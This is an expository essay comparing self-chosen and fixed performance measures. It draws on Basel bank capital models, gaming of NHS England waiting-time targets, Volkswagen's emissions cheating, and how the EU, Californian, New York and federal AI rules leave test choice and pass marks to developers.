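Defenders of internal models argue that they track risk better than crude fixed weights. Figures from Behn and colleagues allow a rough test. They divided the loans under the new approach into four groups, with the same number of loans in each, by the probability of default the bank had reported. They then calculated the capital the Basel formula would have required if the banks had predicted defaults correctly. The last column gives the fixed weight.

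| Reported probability of default | Unsecured loans | Capital per €100, bank's estimate | Capital per €100, actual defaults | Capital per €100, fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | €580 billion | €1.9 | €6.1 | €8 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €147 billion | €3.9 | €7.8 | €8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €121 billion | €6.7 | €9.4 | €8 |
| Above 1.1% | €156 billion | €13.5 | €14.3 | €8 |

The defenders are right about the ranking, since companies that the banks rated as riskier did default more often. A fixed weight ignores this difference, so it requires too much capital for the safest companies and little more than half of what the riskiest ones need.

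But the banks' estimates were too low in every group. They implied a capital requirement of €45.6 billion, while actual defaults implied €80.3 billion. A fixed 8% of the same loans comes to about €80.2 billion, so the crude rule would have got the total almost exactly right but distributed it wrongly. The match is partly luck and covers one country over five years, but a bank's ability to absorb losses depends on the total.

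The missing €34.7 billion is probably an overestimate. Sorting loans by reported risk puts loans whose risk a model happened to underestimate into the lowest group, so defaults there would exceed the estimates even if the errors were honest. But honest errors should also have made the estimates too high in the riskiest group, where defaults were still 1.2 times the prediction.

Internal models may also have had benefits that these figures don't measure. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and they favoured borrowers with low reported risk, which was an aim of the reform. Behn and colleagues do not judge whether this was worth the loss of safety. They note that only large banks could afford the new approach, so the saving in capital helped the biggest banks take business from smaller ones.

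### What supervisors found

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2016 it began a review of their models, described in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). Its 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks found more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious. Among investigations of models for loans to households and small firms, 67% found at least one serious problem with the estimated probability of default. Among those that examined estimates of how much the bank would lose in a default, 95% found at least one serious problem.

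The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their models, but about three-quarters of its 253 decisions restricted or adjusted how a bank could use one. It estimated that its restrictions and the model changes it approved would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need €22 billion more capital. The increase does not measure gaming, because the ECB attributes some deficiencies to unclear rules or to national supervisors' different readings of them. The increase also cannot be compared directly with the German shortfall, which covers only company loans in earlier years.

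The ECB also noticed that it often told banks to document, analyse or justify their approach when they had been free to design it, and was more likely to order a change when the rules were more specific, as with the calculation of default rates. A supervisor who thinks a bank's method is too lenient has less to enforce if the rules don't specify one.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee kept internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. The final part of its third accord, agreed in 2017, sets minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and adds an "output floor", which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from being lower than 72.5% of what the committee's revised standard weights give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8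 billion.

A bank at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But it also gains little by making safer loans, so some of the old problem with fixed weights returns. A bank whose models give €90 billion can still cut its capital by almost a fifth before it reaches the floor. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported Basel Committee figures suggesting that the floor would determine the requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028 (*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*).

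Governments have been slow to apply the floor. The committee first planned to start in January 2022, then moved the date to 2023, with a five-year transition. By May 2025, about 70% of its member jurisdictions had adopted the final standards or were about to, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The European Union applies the floor, but with a slower transition and extra temporary relief, according to Grant Thornton's *Basel III Fragmentation*. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026 and will start applying most of them in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). The floor should reach its full level there by 2030.

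In March 2026, US regulators proposed rules with no general 72.5% floor, and some Europeans took this as a reason to weaken their own. The think tank CEPS (2026) argues the comparison is misleading because the US proposal would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them mainly for trading, leaving much less for a floor to limit.

European banks object that the full standards could raise capital requirements by 10% to 15% for some institutions, according to Eurofi's *Global and EU implementation of Basel III*. CEPS replies that the effect on the sector as a whole is small and that there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. Both claims can be true, since the floor affects only banks whose own figures are far below the standard ones. Among those banks, it treats the ones with unusually safe loans the same as the ones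 with unusually optimistic models.

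## Gaming when the measure is fixed: waiting-time targets in England

A regulator that distrusts self-chosen measures can set the same measure and pass mark for everyone. The British government did this in the 2000s for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, a tax-funded system mostly free to patients. The evidence on the results is unusually good, partly because Scotland and Wales ran very similar health services without the same penalties.

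### Star ratings and managers' jobs

In the late 1990s some patients in England waited more than 18 months for a non-emergency operation. In 2000 the government announced that it would cut the longest permitted wait in steps, from 18 months in March 2001 to 15, 12 and nine months in the following years, and to six months by the end of 2005. Ambulance services, emergency departments and family doctors had their own targets.

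From 2001 to 2005, every NHS organisation in England was publicly rated each year from zero to three stars. The rating was based on about 50 kinds of target, but a few "key targets" counted most, and six of the nine for hospitals concerned waiting. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that 12 hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) got no stars in 2001, and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control.

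Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and likened it to Soviet planning. They compared the published performance figures with findings from auditors, inspectors, a parliamentary committee and the doctors' association on how organisations met the targets. Bevan had helped to develop the ratings while working at the NHS inspectorate.

### Eight minutes, four hours and two days

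From 1996, ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes, but the target achieved little by itself. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives comparable figures for 17 services. In the year to March 2000, only one reached 75%, and two were below 40%. The target began to count towards the star ratings in 2002. In the year to March 2005, 14 of the 17 services beat it, and the worst reached 71%.

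Some of this improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually as the times get longer. Instead, the records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had moved calls there from the minute after.

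A few such corrections can be enough to meet the target. Suppose a service answers 1,000 life-threatening calls, 720 of them within eight minutes and another 50 in the ninth minute. If it records 30 of those 50 as answered within eight minutes, its score rises from 72% to 75%, although no ambulance arrived any sooner.

Services also had some control over which calls counted. The share of emergency calls logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services, and the rules were ambiguous about when the clock started. Corrections around the eight-minute mark probably can't explain a rise from 40% to over 70%, but a narrower definition of a life-threatening call might explain part of it.

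From March 2003, the target for hospital emergency departments was to deal with 90% of patients within four hours. The target rose to 98% in January 2005. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming.

Official figures for 2004-05 show that 96% of patients waited four hours or less, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but faulty memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, however, so patients did notice some improvement.

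Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals gamed the four-hour target. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free to answer other calls. A separate target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and they could meet it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

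Family doctors had to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices met this target by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, so a patient who wanted to see the doctor the following week had to ring again later. In a survey, 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained about this on television to the prime minister, Tony Blair, who seemed unaware of it.

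### Ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion

Researchers had documented three kinds of gaming in the Soviet economy. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with senior officials to look for them in Blair's system of targets for public services, and concluded that all three were present.

A ratchet effect occurs when authorities base next year's target on this year's result. Managers who expect to stay in their jobs then have a reason to hold back, because a very good year would bring a harder target. Soviet factory directors knew to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. A study of NHS cost targets in England in the 1990s found the same pattern.

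A threshold effect is a crowding of results around the pass mark. Organisations below it try to reach it, while those above it have no reason to improve further and may slip back. For example, ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls in eight minutes, and their results clustered just above 75%. Part of the reason may be that some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns. This made the target easier to meet but harder to exceed by much, since rural patients now waited longer.

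Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of something the target leaves out. This is the redirected effort that economists' models predict. The worst English example comes from eye clinics in Bristol, which had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment but none for follow-ups. They met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

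Ratchet effects and threshold effects are difficult to prevent at the same time. The government announced its waiting-time limits years ahead and applied the same ones to every hospital, so a hospital that did well did not make its own future targets harder. But a uniform limit puts no pressure to improve on a hospital that already meets it, and basing each hospital's limit on its past performance would have brought back the ratchet effect.

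### What a met target cannot show

When an ambulance service reports that it reached 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, the government cannot tell from that figure which of four things happened. The service may have become faster without neglecting anything else. It may have become faster on these calls while patients in other categories, including some urgent cases that the rules had misclassified, waited longer. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, as the family doctors did when they stopped taking advance bookings. Or it may have missed the target and changed the records.

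Bevan and Hood argue that officials could tell these cases apart only if they knew how many organisations were willing to game the system, which they did not. Other evidence, such as the full spread of response times, patient surveys, or services without targets, would have helped. But nobody systematically audited the data, most of which came from the organisations under assessment. Ministers had little reason to ask for an audit, because they took credit for the same figures. Soviet supervisors had ignored or even encouraged gaming for a similar reason.

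The evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries. Auditors who visited 41 trusts in 2002 found errors in at least one waiting indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier report had identified nine trusts that wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Bevan and Hood conclude that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed, depending on the inquiry. These inquiries covered different targets and were not designed to estimate a national rate, so the range is only a rough guide. However, the auditors' last round of checks, at 55 trusts, concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends.

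### Waiting times did fall

In March 1998, 67,000 patients in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a non-emergency admission. In March 2005 the official number was 24. Spending on the NHS also rose sharply in these years, so the fall does not by itself show that the targets worked.

In 1999 the UK government handed responsibility for health policy in Scotland and Wales to new administrations, which also increased spending but did not adopt star ratings. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used hospital records to compare the change in England with the change in Scotland between 1997 and 2004. Relative to Scotland, the average wait of treated patients fell by 13 days, and the wait that one in ten of them exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more non-emergency patients than if they had followed the Scottish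 trend.

Most of the 13 days comes from longer waits in Scotland. Apart from a small trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by about 12 days in Scotland and hardly changed in England. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have risen without the targets. This is plausible, because waits also got longer in Wales and Northern Ireland over the same period, but the improvement was smaller than the official English figures suggest.

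Propper and colleagues then compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated in the next three months. A one-percentage-point increase in that share led a hospital to admit just under 1% more patients. It also led to about 2% more "suspensions", which stopped a patient's clock for personal or medical reasons, and nearly 3% more removals from the waiting list.

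Some of these suspensions and removals may have been sensible list maintenance. Propper and colleagues found no sign that care got worse overall. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell faster in England than in Scotland, and hospitals under more pressure did not have higher death rates. But they point out that their measures cover only patients who were treated, while a patient removed from a list may never have been treated in hospital. Death rates would also not have reflected the harm to the Bristol patients who lost their sight.

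The comparison with Wales suggests that fixed targets had little effect without consequences for missing them. Wales had waiting-time targets from 2001, and its health spending grew at a similar rate to England's. But it did not rank hospitals publicly, and managers there believed that failing hospitals got extra money. Besley and colleagues found that, relative to Wales, the English regime cut the number of patients waiting longer than the 18-, 15- and 12-month limits to about zero in a typical hospital. Welsh ambulances had the same 75% target as English ones but stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004.

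The English policy combined stricter targets, threats to managers' jobs and public attention to each hospital. Propper and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the three.

Besley and colleagues also found some gaming in the early years. After the 18-month and 15-month limits came in, more English patients were waiting between three and nine months, apparently because hospitals made room for the longest waiters by leaving others on the list until their own limit approached. Without this gaming, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year. Propper and colleagues, using records of treated patients instead of snapshots of the list, found no clear evidence that hospitals had changed the order of treatment.

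Waiting-time results also depended on which patients were counted. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, show that Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month limit because it left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed an admission or whose condition was a low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28% of the Scottish list. Under English rules, Scotland would have missed its target.

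English hospitals could also shorten official waits by adding patients to the waiting list later. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of patients in England between 2006 and 2009. The patients' official waits fell drastically, but their total wait for hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before the hospital put them on the list.

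### The targets since 2005

The star ratings ended in 2005, but the waiting limits became tighter. According to the Office of Health Economics paper *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the longest permitted wait fell to 18 weeks in 2008. The new limit covered the whole time from the family doctor's referral to the start of treatment, so hospitals no longer gained by delaying a patient's entry to the list.

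One version of the 18-week standard measured the share of patients treated each month who had waited less than 18 weeks, so a hospital lowered its score whenever it treated someone who had waited longer. The NHS dropped that version in 2015 and kept one that counts everyone still waiting. In 2017 it replaced the eight-minute ambulance target because services had been sending several vehicles to the same call to make sure one arrived in time. The main target for the most serious calls is now an average response time of seven minutes, which gives services a reason to speed up every response, even after eight minutes have passed.

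LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 summary of Bevan's research, says that Scotland matched England's performance after it moved towards the English approach by making managers more accountable for targets. The summary also suggests that targets with sanctions work when they measure something important that is hard to manipulate, and it gives ambulance response times as an example. That example is odd because the spike at eight minutes suggests that response times can be manipulated.

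England still has the 18-week and four-hour standards, but hospitals have missed them nationally for about a decade. The NHS last treated 95% of emergency patients within four hours in 2015, and last kept 92% of its waiting patients within 18 weeks in early 2016. The government has promised to meet the 18-week standard again by March 2029. Since September 2025 it has also published quarterly league tables of NHS trusts, and the best performers get more freedom, much as they did under the star ratings. Budgets grew much more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, which supports Propper and colleagues' suggestion that generous funding helped the original targets work.

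### Fixed and open measures compared

A hospital that brings in extra staff for the weeks when officials are counting is adapting to a known test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this automatically, and met US pollution limits only in the laboratory. The official test followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers, and the software recognised it from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in such a test. The measure was sound and the pass mark strict, but the software could distinguish the test from ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in emissions by testing the cars on the road.

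People could detect the ambulance corrections and the rigged cars because everyone knew what the number was supposed to measure. A spike at eight minutes was suspicious only because every service had the same eight-minute target. If each service had chosen its own measure, one might have reported its average response time, another the share of calls it reached within ten minutes, and a third its patients' satisfaction. All three figures could have been accurate, and no inspector would have found a spike. Nobody could have compared England with Wales, or shown that some services reached fewer than 40% of life-threatening emergencies in time while another reached more than 75%.

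A fixed measure pushes every organisation in the same direction at once, so whatever it leaves out can suffer across a whole service, as the follow-up appointments did in Bristol. A self-chosen measure is less likely to cause this harm, because an organisation that already does well on it has little need to change how it works. For the same reason, it is less likely to bring the kind of improvement that patients with long waits saw in England.

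Much of the English gaming exploited details that the measures left open, such as which calls counted as life-threatening, when the clock started, or who was on the list. Tighter definitions can close some of these gaps, as the common graduation-rate formula did for American high schools. But they would not have protected the patients in Bristol, because no target covered their appointments.

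## What AI laws require to be tested, and who picks the tests

AI laws usually name a danger or a quality that the developer must test for, but let the developer decide how to test and what result is good enough. The British government, by contrast, chose both the measure and the pass mark for every hospital in England.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed testing rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products such as medical scanners that already need outside assessment before sale. Article 9 requires the company that puts such a system on the market (the provider) to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must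 declare the level and the metrics in its instructions for use.

The provider must define its metrics before testing, so it cannot lawfully run ten tests and then choose which one counts. It must also keep dated test reports. But it does not have to file its metrics with anyone before testing, so an inspector would struggle to detect trial runs that the provider left out of its records.

Programmers use "accuracy" for the share of answers a system gets right. The Act uses it more loosely, for how well a system does the job its provider designed it for. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this leaves open with the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. A program that tells everybody they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time. A program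 that finds 10 of the 20 cancers and raises 50 false alarms is right 99.4% of the time, and one that finds 19 and raises 500 false alarms is right 95% of the time. Ranking the three programs by the share of cancers they find reverses this order.

That second measure is also flawed, because a program that told everybody they had cancer would get a perfect score. Choosing between the two measures, or balancing them, means deciding how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for each early diagnosis, which is a value judgement as much as a technical one. The Act leaves that decision to the provider, but the provider's technical documentation must list the metrics, justify them for the system in question, and report accuracy for particular groups of people as well as overall. An authority that reads the documentation can dispute the justification, though the Act gives it no number to cite.

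In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, and an independent assessor checks only certain systems. The European standards bodies (CEN-CENELEC) are drafting a technical standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Following it will be voluntary, but authorities will presume that a company that follows it complies with the law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the finished standard to describe how to select, measure and validate metrics without setting acceptable levels of performance. Their prediction has some support, since standards bodies tend to avoid value judgements, experts disagree about acceptable error rates, and existing international standards on software testing also concentrate on procedure.

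Companies do not yet have to comply with any of these rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also let smaller companies fill in a simplified form instead of the full technical documentation. They narrow the rules for products, since AI used only for convenience, user assistance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

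### General-purpose models in the European Union

Separate rules, in effect since August 2025, cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

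Few standardised protocols existed for such evaluations. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and found no standards for evaluation quality. Results could change with the wording of the questions, and one test gave noticeably different scores when researchers ran it ten times. They also criticised Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3, which tested whether the model would comply with requests for harmful content but did not account for users cheaply removing the safeguards from a model they had downloaded. The test may have been accurate for the model as Meta released it but a poor proxy for the harm people could do with it.

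A regulator can therefore cite "state of the art" in an argument, but the term gives it little basis for measurement. The companies being assessed also do much of the research that determines what the state of the art is.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Most of the leading developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, each company writes a safety framework and assesses its models for at least four risks:

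- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code thus sets part of what a company must measure. It also requires tests rigorous enough to draw out a model's full abilities, so a few superficial questions are not enough. But the company still picks the tests and defines the capability levels at which it would consider a risk unacceptable. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

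Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. As Paskov and colleagues point out, the Act also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the only place in the Act where a public body can choose the measure for a general-purpose model. The power is meant for cases where the company's own information is insufficient or officials suspect a systemic risk, so it does not give the public a regular comparison between models.

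### American laws for frontier developers

Congress has not passed a general law on testing AI models, and the most important American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

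The statute defines catastrophic risk quite precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers cannot count such incidents in advance, so they have to test for something else, such as how well the model answers questions about virology. Such a test is only a distant proxy for catastrophic risk, and the law leaves the choice of test to the developer.

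California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes published promises binding, which improves on the earlier voluntary commitments. But it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a broken promise to "consider a range of evidence" is much harder to prove than a broken promise to meet a numerical threshold on a named test. When the European Central Bank reviewed banks' risk models, it similarly found that it could order firmer changes where the rules were specific.

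New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's approach, so the large developers it covers will also write their own frameworks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. An office with expert staff could eventually learn to tell a serious framework from a token one. Coglianese and Lazer thought a regulator needs that ability before it lets firms manage their own risks.

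At the federal level, there is a voluntary White House accord instead of a statute. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it.

### What an auditor compares with what

Several of these laws and proposals rely on outside auditors. An outside audit limits a company's choice of measure only if the auditor applies a standard that the company did not write. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an independent auditor, from 2030, to report on whether each large developer had complied with its own safety protocol. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill. Such an audit would have exposed a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor would have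 had to approve a company that promised only easy tests and ran them all.

The European rules mix the two approaches. An assessor of a high-risk system applies the Act's requirements, but one of these is "appropriate" accuracy, and the assessor starts from the provider's explanation of what is appropriate. Under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators can test the model itself, but the company decides which results count as unacceptable.

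Two Californian bills from 2025 take other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state license private organisations to set standards for AI developers and certify those who meet them, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The licensed organisations would then choose the measures and pass marks. But if there were several, a developer could still select its metric by choosing its certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. That could remove some bad auditors, but it would not give auditors a standard to apply.

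Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. The audits will limit a developer's choice of measures only to the extent that auditors are allowed to question its tests and thresholds, not just its paperwork.

### A fixed measure with an open door: New York City's hiring law

By contrast, New York City chose the statistic for the bias audits it requires. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or decide promotions. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

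The statistic is the "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb they call the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

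Even a fixed statistic can be a weak proxy. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of women's share to men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law's metrics for not reflecting how employers use the tools.

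The larger gap is in the law's scope. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets this definition, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

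*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers then emailed employers to check. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed.

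These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because some may not use such software and others may use it in ways the rules do not cover. Wright and colleagues coined "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one. Similarly, readers cannot assume the worst about a chemical plant that reports no test results when many plants have never run a test. The sample was also skewed towards large employers and those that hire graduates of Cornell University, where the students were enrolled, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

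Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers published, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been that fair, but Wright and colleagues thought this unlikely. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the employers' incentives. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio on a public website could hurt the employer in a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer posted ratios below 0.8 for two groups and then took the report down. It may have stopped using the software in the city, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

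The gaps also affect the audits' figures. City rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A fifth of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' collection were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits covering the law's first 16 months, but these included only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many applicants in these audits had not stated their race or sex, and tools that appeared to meet the four-fifths rule could often be violating it when those applicants were taken into account.

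An active regulator could have corrected some of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, summarizes the New York State Comptroller's review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints from the public, but when the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

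The EU's AI Act similarly lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and so avoid most of the duties. The provider must record its reasons and show them to authorities on request, which is more than New York requires of employers. But as in New York, the difficulty of counting the systems that ought to be covered will make it hard to tell whether the rules are working.

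### Federal agencies and their own AI

The US government also has rules for the AI it uses itself, set out in memo M-25-21, which OMB, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, an agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it, in conditions that reflect the real world. The agency must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose, expected benefit and risks, have a reviewer inside the agency but independent of the project look for gaps, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced had also told agencies to follow the best testing practice in their field where one existed.

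The table shows who makes the five choices under each set of rules, and the status of those rules in October 2026. "Developer" includes the companies that the EU calls providers.

| Rules | Construct | Measure and test conditions | Pass mark | Evaluator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law: accuracy for a purpose that the developer defines | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
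| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law: "systemic risk" | Developer, within the "state of the art" | Developer | Developer; Commission may step in | In effect since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Code: four risks, plus others the developer identifies | Developer, under quality rules | Developer | Developer and, with exceptions, outsiders | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
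| California SB 53 | Law: catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law: similar to California's | Developer | Developer | Developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Licensed private body | Licensed private body | Licensed private body | Licensed private body | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law: race and sex bias | City fixes the statistic; employer and auditor supply the data | None | Auditor hired by the employer | Enforced since July 2023 |
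| OMB memo M-25-21 | Agency, for each system | Agency | Agency | Agency, with an internal reviewer | In effect since April 2025 |

Apart from SB 813, every row leaves the pass mark either to the evaluated party or to nobody.

### Does public law already have a model?

Ho and colleagues argue that American lawmakers do not need to invent a system for evaluating AI, because federal law already requires agencies to set goals, measure results and test what they buy. They say the usual methods (benchmarks, red teaming, impact assessments and audits) all lack a control group, so none can show what difference a system makes. A benchmark can show that a program diagnoses sample cases correctly, but not that a hospital using it misdiagnoses fewer patients, which also depends on whether doctors follow its advice and how it fits into their working day.

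Ho and colleagues find the missing evaluation methods in three areas of law. Agencies already report yearly under the Government Performance and Results Act. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to plan evaluations of their significant programmes, and OMB's guidance on it favours randomised trials. Procurement rules let an agency test a product before and after buying it, and make the seller responsible for proving that it meets the contract. Ho and colleagues would apply these methods in tiers. Every AI project would have published performance measures, riskier ones would also have continuous quality checks, and the most important would go through a pilot or a randomised trial.

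A trial in Colorado shows what the top tier can add. State officials who decide unemployment claims tested a generative AI tool that helped them gather facts. An agency that had measured only user satisfaction, or compared results with past performance, would have reported a success. But the trial found no time saving over the control group, though it did suggest that the tool might make decisions more consistent across reviewers.

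The record of these laws is the main argument against relying on them, and Ho and colleagues set out much of it themselves. The Department of Homeland Security uses a system that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. In its business case for maintaining the system, the department reported above-target results on every measure, including uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of drugs seized, but it gave no figure for accuracy or false alarms. The Social Security Administration's goal for disability claims in 2023 was 164 days, and it took 218. Its next target was an easier 215 days. Both agencies met the legal duty to measure while showing habits that auditors have found across the government for decades.

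Another weakness of the Evidence Act is that agencies decide which programmes are significant. Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its evaluation plan for 2025 does not mention AI. Nor do the plans of seven other agencies that Ho and colleagues checked. The Department of Labor's plan shrank from 26 projects for 2023 and 2024 to two for 2026. Lack of money explains part of this, since Congress gave agencies no dedicated funds for evaluation. The Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people working on evaluation full time.

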